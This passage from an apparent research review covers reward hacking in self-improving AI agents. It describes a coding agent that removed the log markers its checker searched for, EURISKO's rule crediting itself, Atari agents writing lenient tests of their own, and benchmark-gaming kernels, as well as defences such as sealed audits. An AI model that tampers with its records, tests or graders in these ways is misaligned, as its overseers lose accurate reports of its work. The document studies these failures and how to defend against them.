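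The selector chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so it prevented the decline by discarding every later revision. Cagan and colleagues suggest that this worked because the optimiser was not given the selection criterion when it wrote the prompts. But the revisions responded to errors on the same development notes, and the loop already compared prompts by F1. A simpler explanation is that choosing among seven finished prompts gives fewer chances to overfit than guiding each new revision, and keeps the earliest prompt available.

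The selector also missed the best brain-fog prompt, which came from round 2. The gap between F1 scores of 0.25 and 0.44 could come from a single note, because finding one positive note with one false alarm gives 0.25, and finding two with one false alarm gives 0.44. Cagan and colleagues also report a 331% improvement over an expert list of search terms, but that list marked every note as positive.

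More positive examples might help. In an earlier study, the same group tuned prompts on a balanced set of notes and then tested them on notes where the condition occurred at its natural frequency, according to HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026). A balanced set of 200 notes would contain 100 positive examples instead of about six.

Other prompt optimisers have peaked early. In *From Answers to Policies* (2026), GEPA and ACE worked from 50 clinical cases. GEPA found its final prompt after 86 of 2,066 attempts at individual cases, and ACE reached its best validation score at checkpoint 7 of 55.

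A separate validation set can show when an agent should change its approach. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent added maths advice to a prompt, which raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%. The agent recorded this result and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

An accuracy score may also fail to show how fragile a prompt is. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* found that even accurate prompts could give different answers when reworded. Adding stability to the score reduced the number of answers that changed.

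### Gains that held up with other judges

Optimising prompts against an LLM judge can also produce real improvements. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, searched for better prompts without correct answers to check against. A judge compared two prompts' outputs on the same input and chose the better one. The system concentrated its comparisons on prompts that might still be the best, and occasionally replaced weak prompts with variants of strong ones. The winner was the prompt that beat the most rivals, where beating a rival meant winning more than half of the comparisons between them.

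In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, produced the outputs and judged the comparisons. It also gave the final scores on MS MARCO, a set of questions from a search engine. To test whether the gains depended on this model, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from their method and ten from SPO, a rival method that also relies on a judge. Models from other families then scored the saved outputs from 1 to 5 against reference answers.

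| Judge | Prompt Duel Optimizer | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The advantage persisted with every judge, which is evidence that it did not come from a preference peculiar to Llama. But both methods optimised against a judge, so comparing them would not reveal any inflation common to both. Agreement among model families isn't conclusive either, since Zhou found that training against one judge also made wrong answers more convincing to others. The reference answers make this test stronger than another round of judging without them.

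A small human study also supported Llama's scores. Ten volunteers compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and on average they preferred the higher-scoring answer 87% of the time.

The strongest evidence comes from 16 reasoning tasks with known answers, where the Prompt Duel Optimizer had the highest accuracy on 13 among methods that used no labels. In a task about tracking seven objects, accuracy rose from 49.9% with no special prompt to 64.1%. On two tasks, however, the chosen prompt did slightly worse than no special prompt.

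The results depended on how well the judge could recognise a correct answer. When two prompts gave different answers to the object-tracking questions, Llama chose the correct one 89% of the time. On a geometry task it did so only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The geometry prompt it selected scored 59.8%, while the one selected from the same candidates using labelled examples scored 71.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised the correct geometry answer 87% of the time, and using it as the judge led to better prompts.

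### Keeping a judge calibrated

A reliable judge can become less accurate when the material it grades changes, which Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call judge drift in *PromptOps*. They studied judges that rated customer-service conversations for bias, toxicity and use of personal information. Each judge rated 500 conversation turns, and an optimiser periodically revised the judge's prompt using human ratings of the turns so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human ratings.

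Before the change, the revised judges were more accurate than a judge whose prompt stayed fixed. This advantage shrank immediately afterwards for all twelve combinations of judge and optimisation method, and some runs fell behind the fixed prompt. In one set of runs, where the optimiser rewrote only the scoring rubric, the judge's error was 58% lower than with the fixed prompt before the change, 12% higher after it, and 25% lower by the end.

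By the end, all twelve combinations again outperformed the fixed prompt, though most by less than they had earlier. In a smaller test of the rubric method, revising the prompt when recent errors grew too large gave an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 when revising it on a fixed schedule.

These recoveries relied on immediate human ratings, which Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge are unrealistic in normal use. A self-optimising agent can cause a similar shift itself, because each accepted revision changes the outputs its judge grades. To recalibrate the judge in the same way, people would have to rate some of the agent's latest work.

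## A coding agent that removed the markers its evaluator looked for

An agent that rewrites its own program can corrupt its score more than a prompt optimiser can, because a prompt optimiser edits only text, while the agent's program may include the code that records what the agent did. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which an agent reached the highest possible score by changing that record.

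### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can edit the Python code around the model. The system tests each change on programming problems, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being picked rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
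2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the problems and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the problems. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores badly.

The acceptance test is therefore lenient, and the proxy score mainly affects which agents are used to produce new ones. Zhang and colleagues keep weak agents because a poor version can lead to a good one later. In one run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents.

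After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are now dated, but they reflect real improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it.

### Tool calls that never happened

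Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without making the call. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run any.

To detect these invented calls, the researchers had the agent's program write markers into the log whenever it made a real call. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too. A checking function searched the model's own text for markers, and finding one meant that the model had invented a call.

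Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for having no invented calls in the log. If the log had none, the agent could earn a second point for using a tool every time the program called the model. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because a model that invents calls on one task is likely to do so on others.

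Two agents stood out over 150 iterations. Node 96, numbered by its place in the archive, scored 1.67. If the function awarded only whole points, this means full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the logging to make invented calls easier to detect, then tried several remedies. One remedy deleted a call from the model's text if the program had no record of making it. This removes false results that could mislead the agent later, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing calls.

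Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. The second replaced the markers with a new log format, which still recorded each tool's name, input and result but under different labels. The model's invented calls no longer contained the markers, so the checking function found nothing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the change did not solve the underlying problem.

The agent removed the markers even though the researchers had told it not to change them. It is less clear whether it meant to defeat the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, and a programmer might make the same edit to tidy up a log.

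Zhang and colleagues say only that they "observed" the hacking. They print the code change as evidence and don't mention an automatic alarm. They monitored scores and code changes throughout, and the archive records each agent's ancestry, so a suspicious score can be traced to a particular edit. They don't report an independent count of invented calls for either agent, so the size of node 96's real improvement is unknown.

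### Hiding the checking function

The agents could not see the checking functions while they rewrote their code. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they give no figures. Hiding the functions did not protect the markers, which were in the agent's own program and mentioned in its instructions.

Hiding the scoring code can also make honest improvement harder. An earlier system, described in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), starts with an "improver", a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP then applies the improver to itself:

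Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û, called the meta-utility, measures how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to other tasks. The idea is that a program good at improving other programs may also be good at improving itself.

When the researchers replaced the scoring function's source code with an English description, STOP made substantial improvements less often. Access to the scoring code may therefore help an agent find both real improvements and shortcuts, although the evidence for each comes from a different system.

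Zhang and colleagues argue that a meta-utility doesn't always reward the skills needed for self-improvement. They chose programming benchmarks because an agent rewrites its own code by programming, so one that improves on the benchmark should also get better at rewriting itself. That argument doesn't apply to the experiment on invented calls, because node 114 got a perfect score without becoming a better programmer.

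### Changing the record or exploiting the test

Tampering with a score is different from exploiting a weakness in a test that stays intact. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make this distinction formal. They write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. If Θ* is what the designers intended and Θₜ is what is in force at time t, then

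observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*).

In the main example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version in which the agent can reverse the sign of a setting by standing on a particular tile. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and three rocks. An agent that leaves the setting alone can earn at most 1. If the agent first uses the tile to make rocks count as +1 and then pushes everything into the goal area, its observed reward is 1 + 3 = 4, while the intended reward is 1 − 3 = −2.

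The reward function can also receive false information about the world while its settings stay correct, which Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. In the score R(ℓ(S); Θ), this tampering affects ℓ(S), the record of the world that the grader reads. An agent can raise this score in four ways, illustrated here with the grid and the tool-call experiment.

| Route to a higher score | On the grid | With tool calls |
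|---|---|---|
| Do the work (changes S) | Push the diamond to the goal | Stop inventing calls |
| Exploit the test (changes S) | Split the diamond so that it counts twice | Make a pointless real call every time |
| Tamper with the grader (changes Θ) | Reverse the sign for rocks | Rewrite the checking function |
| Tamper with the record (changes ℓ) | Paint the rocks to look like diamonds | Stop writing the markers |

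Node 114 took the last route. The checking function worked as before, but the log no longer contained the markers it was meant to detect. Agents that write their own tests control Θ as part of their job.

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to find out where an agent could gain from tampering. Arrows show what can affect what, and an agent can gain by influencing something only if it lies on a path from the agent's decisions to its reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine has two such paths:

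- edit → agent's behaviour → log → score
- edit → logging code → log → score

The agent needs only the first path to improve honestly. Moving the logging code out of its reach would remove the second path, but hiding the checking function leaves both in place. The diagrams can rule out tampering but can't predict it, because a path shows only that tampering might raise the score.

EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the early 1980s, produced examples of both tampering with a test and exploiting one. Lenat used it to design fleets for a tournament of a space-battle game with over a hundred pages of rules (*EURISKO*, 1983). Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Its fleet won the 1981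 tournament.

Lenat called such discoveries loopholes, with little application to real naval design. EURISKO exploited the rules of the game without tampering with them, which served Lenat's goal of winning. The organisers changed the rules the next year to remove the weaknesses EURISKO had found, but the program won again with a different fleet.

The program EURISKO gave each of its rules a worth of up to 1,000, based on how useful the rule had been. One rule it had created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not at first see what made H59 so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

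This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Changing the rules of the game had been enough to close the loopholes in the tournament, but to stop H59, Lenat eventually had to put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

### Judging future changes by present goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent would not want to corrupt its own goals. For example, an agent that wants to win at chess has no reason to make itself stop caring about winning, because it would then win fewer games. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem and identified the conditions under which it fails.

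At each step in the model, the agent chooses a move and can also choose its goals for the next step. A utility function represents the agent's goals by giving each outcome a value between 0 and 1. Three kinds of agent differ in how they evaluate the future.

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goals it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges by its present goals but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
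- A realistic agent judges by its present goals and predicts how it would act after the change.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see how the three agents would respond, suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant utility of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Suppose also that the program averages 0.5 per step by its original goals if it keeps them, but only 0.1 if it replaces them and stops trying to win.

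| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of replacing them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replace them |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keep them |

The ignorant agent has no reason to change its goals, but it may do so by accident because it sees no difference between the options. The theorem applies to the realistic agent. If its first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal for its original goals, at least in the situations it actually meets. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when doing so is strictly better, but the later theorem also holds when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

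The theorem applies only if the agent knows what its changes will do. It also implies that the agent will protect whatever goals it begins with, so a realistic agent with badly specified goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct them.

Everitt and colleagues state the most important limit for node 114 in a footnote. Their result doesn't rule out a chess agent that leaves its utility function alone and alters the chessboard program to get a high reward without winning. This is input tampering, and an agent whose goal is a high reward might well choose it. Node 114 likewise left its grader unchanged and altered the record, which a realistic agent could do without violating the theorem.

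### Selection without goals

The argument has a more basic problem here because nothing in the Darwin Gödel Machine has to evaluate a change by its present goals. Selection by score can spread a harmful change that no agent's goals favored, as with the contract agent that draws its edits at random.

Suppose every parent tries to reduce invented calls, but one edit in a hundred accidentally breaks the markers. The chance that at least one of 150 edits does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. The resulting agent gets a high score and is more likely to become a parent. If selection were exactly proportional to score and both nodes had the same number of offspring, node 114 would be 20% more likely to be chosen than node 96. Its descendants would inherit the new log format and the inflated score unless a later edit restored the markers.

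The system as a whole resembles the hedonistic agent. It scores each new version from a log that the new version writes, much as the hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will then have. To resemble the realistic agent, it would have to run every candidate with the original logging code. The markers would have reappeared in Node 114's invented calls and lowered its score. This safeguard would work whatever the model intended, provided the agent couldn't edit the logging code or interfere with its input.

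Judging agents by their descendants would not have the same effect. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descent to guide its search. This suits a search for agents that produce good offspring, but if an agent passes on a broken log, its descendants' scores are inflated too, and the whole line looks productive.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed because of limited computing power, and suggested that future versions could let agents improve them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents, like Gödel Agent, already lets agents edit the self-modification procedure. Lenat's solution of keeping some of the code out of the program's reach becomes harder to use as agents can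 rewrite more of their own code.

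## Game-playing programs accepted on tests the agent wrote

An agent that writes its own tests can change how it is graded without breaking any rule. Guo, Cao and colleagues studied such agents on five Atari games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. A language model edited both a program that plays the game and the tests used to judge it. Every final program did well on those tests, but many played worse than random button presses.

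### Ten rounds of edits

Each run starts with a weak program and a first set of tests. In every round, the model submits new versions of both. The self-score is the new program's score on the new tests, from 0 to 1. In the unprotected runs, the new versions always replace the old ones.

After ten rounds, the researchers estimated the true score by running the final program through 30 hidden games with slightly different rules. For example, the game could repeat the program's previous move instead of making its new one, so a program needed some tolerance for error.

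For all 35 pairs of model and game, the final program had a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of these programs had true scores below random play. The table gives the true scores and marks those below random play with an asterisk. The last column gives the range of each model's self-scores across the five games.

| | Breakout | Pong | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Self-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
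| Random play | 1.7 | −20.7 | 148 | 68 | 307 | – |
| Human player | 30.5 | 14.6 | 1,669 | 42,055 | 6,952 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | −21* | 310 | 110 | 204* | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | −16.2 | 282 | 71 | 1,572 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | −21* | 137* | 0* | 364 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | −21* | 70* | 80 | 345 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0* | −21* | 0* | 0* | 180* | 0.92 to 0.96 |
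| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | −21* | 270 | 100 | 550 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | −21* | 272 | 0* | 879 | 1.00 in every game |

Six of the 15 programs that scored below random play are Pong programs that lost every game 21–0, which is barely worse than random. The others include some complete failures, such as Qwen's Breakout program, which never broke a brick but had a self-score of 0.92. Self-scores did not distinguish the 15 programs from the other 20, averaging 0.93 for the 15 and 0.92 for the rest.

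Part of the gap may come from the changed rules, which the model had no access to. A program could pass sensible tests of the ordinary game and still do badly under the changed rules. But they are unlikely to explain a score of zero, since even random play scores above zero under the same conditions.

Models can write much better programs than these. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 that reached the maximum Breakout score of 864 and won at Pong by 21–0. That agent saw real scores and video of its games, and the games did not repeat its moves at random. At 387 points, its Breakout program returned the ball reliably but was stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. The agent found the loop in a video and fixed it by occasionally shifting where the paddle met the ball. The stuck version would have scored nearly full marks on a self-written test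 of how often it returned the ball.

### Good programs that later edits destroyed

A low final score can mean that the model never wrote a good program, or that it wrote one and then made it worse with later edits. In one unprotected Breakout run, DeepSeek's program reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout, giving the model no sign of either decline.

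Weng writes that code changes can undo earlier successes, for example when a new rule fixes one failure but breaks an older case, or when a patch changes something that other parts of the program rely on. Weng recommends turning past successes into permanent tests and recorded games. But in the loop that Guo and colleagues studied, the model could rewrite any test it had written to protect an earlier success.

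Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to damage good programs, while stronger ones are more stable. Their Breakout figures don't clearly support this. In a comparison of four models, unprotected GPT-5.5 finished 9.5 points below its best program's score of 17.0. Gemini finished 10.0 points below its best of 19.9, and DeepSeek finished only 5.8 below its best of 18.0.

Agents can also lose abilities when they revise themselves for new work. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a customer-service workflow on simple tasks, then had an optimiser rewrite it for complex ones. The optimiser kept adding validation steps. Each was a reasonable response to a failed case, but together they made the workflow reject valid actions and give up on tasks it could have finished. When the researchers added reminders of the original workflow's goals and output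 rules, the final score was 52.8% instead of 41.8% on simple tasks, and 33.4% instead of 23.9% on complex ones. These figures compare two finished workflows, so they show the effect of the reminders but not how much either workflow's performance had declined.

Yu and colleagues explain the loss with a formula. Suppose an agent is already at its best on the old tasks and takes a small step of size η in the direction g, which helps with a new task. Its loss on the old tasks then rises by about

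(η²/2) × gᵀHg,

where H measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A step does little harm if it changes only what the old tasks don't depend on. The formula applies directly to model weights. For a program it is only an analogy, because code doesn't change in small, smooth steps.

These losses are not universal. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write notes or skills for themselves while trading in simulated markets. Each agent learned about one kind of market, took a hidden test, learned about three unrelated kinds and took the same test again. An agent that never changed lost some points between the two tests through chance variation. Seven of the eight methods that kept notes or skills lost less than this on average. The exception, SkillOpt, lost 0.53 points more, and nearly all of the excess came from the worst tenth of its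 results. A study with only a few runs could easily miss losses this concentrated.

Lin and colleagues also found that the agents produced some updates with large gains on hidden tests but adopted updates that did much worse on them. Choosing better among existing candidates could therefore help even if the agents never wrote better updates.

### Stricter rules for the agent's own tests

Guo and colleagues tried three remedies that still accept programs based on the agent's own tests. One of them, the "monotone" rule, lets the model make its tests stricter but never easier. For example, if a Breakout test requires a program to return 90 of 100 balls that fall in the centre of the screen, the model may raise the requirement to 99. A program that cannot reach the corners can still pass.

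The "discriminative" rule requires the program to beat a trivial alternative, such as a paddle that never moves. This excludes tests that any program would pass. The rule doesn't protect earlier progress, because a program whose score falls from 18 points to 7 still beats a motionless paddle.

When a candidate program fails the agent's own tests, the self-test gate restores the previous program and the previous tests. This can keep a worse program from replacing a good one, but only if the worse program fails the tests. The table gives the average true score on Breakout over three runs and includes two versions of an outside audit.

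| Model | No protection | Monotone | Discriminative | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
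| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The monotone and discriminative rules each did worse than no protection for four of the six models. If a rule made no difference, a result at least this bad would occur about a third of the time, so the figures show no benefit but don't establish harm. The five models that finished with the self-test gate averaged 9.6, compared with 9.8 without protection. Self-scores stayed high under all three rules. Guo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the errors of any test that relies only on evidence the agent can see.

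### A sealed outside audit

Their own remedy, SEAL, leaves the agent's tests in place for debugging but no longer lets them decide what to accept. An audit program outside the agent's control runs the incumbent and the candidate through hidden games, which are separate from those in the final evaluation. If b is the incumbent's average score and c is the candidate's, the audit accepts the candidate when

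c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|).

The settings δ and ρ determine how much worse a candidate may be. If the candidate fails the audit, both the old program and the old tests are restored. Guo and colleagues say the method depends on four conditions.

- The designers fix the audit's games and rules, so the agent can't choose easy ones.
- The agent can't see the games, the rules or the scores, so it can't fit its program to them.
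- The agent learns only whether the audit accepted or rejected its candidate, so the audit's score can't become a new target.
- A clearly worse candidate never replaces the incumbent.

On Breakout, all six models did better with the sealed audit than without protection. If the audit made no difference, this would happen one time in 64. The average score rose from 9.1 to 21.5, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the runs varied widely. Doubao's best and worst runs with the sealed audit were 52 points apart, so at least one of its three audited runs must have scored below 18, which is less than its average without protection.

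Guo and colleagues also tested the audit with four models on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They report that it improved the result in nine of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. One of the nine is doubtful because the paper gives GPT-5.5's unprotected score on Ms. Pac-Man as 879 in one table and 779 in another, and the score with the audit was 801. In Pong, GPT-5.5's final score rose from −21 to −6 with the audit. The audit only blocks edits and can't produce a better strategy, so the unprotected model had probably found one and then lost it in a later edit.

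In a longer DeepSeek run on Breakout, the audit accepted two early candidates and then rejected all 19 that followed. The rejected programs had audit scores between 5.7 and 8.0, far below the incumbent's. But the second acceptance was apparently a mistake, because that candidate raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Both scores are averages over a limited number of games, so either could be wrong. If the audit was wrong, the worse of the two accepted programs stayed in place for the rest of the run.

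Accepting slightly worse candidates can also let losses accumulate, because the audit compares each candidate with the current program rather than the best so far. If ρ were 10%, ten accepted candidates in a row could each lose a tenth of the current score, leaving 35% of the original.

### The same number of proposals

The Breakout comparison above gave some rules more proposals than others, which could have helped those rules do better. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout comparison in which every rule got the same number.

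| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average loss from best program | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The audit gained 7.7 points over no protection, and the self-test gate gained 6.2 without any outside evidence. The best programs scored about the same under all three rules (14.6, 14.4 and 15.8, found by adding the last two rows). Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping a good program once the model had found it.

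Even a gate that rejects edits at random can help preserve a good program. Suppose each accepted edit has a one-in-five chance of ruining the program. It then survives ten edits about 11% of the time. If the gate rejected half of the edits, only five would be applied, and the program would survive about 33% of the time. But the gate would also discard half of the improvements.

The remaining 1.5 points between the self-test gate and the audit came almost entirely from a higher peak, which could be luck. Scores with the self-test gate also differed between the two Breakout comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in the first and 19.9 in the second, while MiniMax scored 12.8 and then 1.6. These results are too variable to show how much an outside audit adds to a rule that simply keeps the incumbent more often.

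### Revealing the audit's scores

In another version of the audit, the model saw the numerical scores after a rejection. Five of the six models did worse than with the sealed audit, and the sixth, DeepSeek, did equally well with both. The average was 15.4, compared with 21.5 for the sealed audit, but still well above the 9.1 without protection. Doubao accounts for about 60% of the difference between the two audits, and its sealed runs varied the most.

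A well-understood reason to hide test scores is that people can use them to raise their results without getting better at the task. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Someone submits 200 sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept sets are right about 54% of the time, but the majority vote scores about 80%. On new questions, the same method would score 50%.

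Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that limits this kind of overfitting. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. They prove that its error after k submissions grows no faster than the cube root of log k, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of k. But the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting on submissions from a real competition.

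In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) attacked a reused audit that returned precise scores. In all 20 runs, the attack made apparent progress exceed real progress by more than 1.64, their threshold for sampling error. The excess averaged 3.24. Rounding the scores, or releasing them only for clear improvements, kept the excess below the threshold.

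Attacks like these rely on many queries. The models in the Breakout experiment had ten rounds and saw scores only after rejections, which seems too little information to overfit the audit in this way. Doubao's lower result may have another cause, such as chance or a change in the kind of edits it made after seeing a score.

Hiding the scores may also do little harm to an agent's performance. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based research agents either a full validation score for each model they trained or a single bit showing whether it was the best so far. The single bit worked as well or better. Overfitting became common only when the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result above all else. The validation result then exceeded the held-out result by more than 10% at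 38 of 102 checkpoints. These agents could also learn from their training data, so hiding the scores might do more harm to an agent that has only its own tests.

Even accept-or-reject decisions reveal information about a reused audit. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that sealed audits such as SEAL do not account for this. Their own rule, REUSE, counts the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current round. With one candidate per round, two acceptances in ten rounds could have occurred in 45 different orders. REUSE divides its permitted chance of error among all these sequences, so a candidate needs stronger evidence as the run goes on.

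Sun and colleagues tested this on programs that classify types of forest, over 200 rounds with up to eight candidates each. A simple rule, used for comparison, always adopted the candidate with the largest gain on a reused set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, it accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted about 95 changes, all of which were real improvements according to a separate set of 50,000 examples. Yet accuracy rose by almost the same amount, 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. The useless changes probably had little effect, unlike the edits that cut DeepSeek's Breakout score from 17.6 to 7.5.

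## Code optimisers that see only part of the evaluation

An agent that can't edit its grader lacks the control that the Atari agents had over their own tests, but it may still be able to run the grader after every change and keep whatever scores best. Researchers at Weco AI, which builds agents for optimising code, have measured how often the resulting higher scores don't reflect real improvement. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave agents short optimisation problems, and in *SpecBench* (2026) they moved on to much longer programs. In both studies, the agent could run one set of tests while the researchers kept another set hidden.

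### Kernels that are fast only on their own

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. The first study used 43 kernel problems from a benchmark called KernelBench. Each came with a working version in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and the agent had to write a faster one. The public score was the kernel's speedup when it ran alone. For the hidden score, the researchers put the finished kernel into programs that train whole AI models and measured how fast the training ran.

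They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar puzzles from programming contests. Here the agent saw its score on a limited number of test cases, and the hidden score came from the full set.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each controlled the same agent for 100 steps. At each step, the agent edited the code, ran the public test and chose which version to build on. The agent had five configurations, which differed only in whether and when the model reviewed its own run for signs of hacking. Each model attempted each problem three times in each configuration.

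Zhao and colleagues counted a kernel as reward hacking if

public speedup > 1 and training speedup ≤ 1,

or if the training program failed. On ALE-Bench, they looked for a gain on the public cases without a gain on the full set. By these rules, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were hacking. In the configuration without self-review, the KernelBench rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini and 84.0% for Claude. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often, but its public gains exceeded its real ones by the widest margin on average.

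The rule doesn't separate exploits from honest work that makes little difference. If an operation takes up a share f of the training time and a new kernel runs it s times as fast, training as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 1% of training time speeds up training by only 0.5%. If measurements of training speed have a standard deviation of 1%, this legitimate kernel would appear to bring no gain about three times in ten, and would then count as hacking.

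Large speedups in single kernels often shrink when the whole program is timed. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites the FastKernels benchmark, in which kernels that were several times as fast on their own sped up the software around them by a factor of 1.25 at most. If an operation takes up 20% of the running time, even an infinitely fast kernel for it would speed up the whole program only by that same factor.

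A slow baseline can also make new code look like an improvement when it isn't. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that the kernels GPT-5.5 wrote were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch overall. When the researchers let PyTorch use TF32, a faster number format, the figure fell to 0.88, so the new kernels were slower than PyTorch.

### Exploiting the clock

Some kernels are fast because they exploit flaws in the test. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking. One exploit depends on the evaluator using the same input many times.

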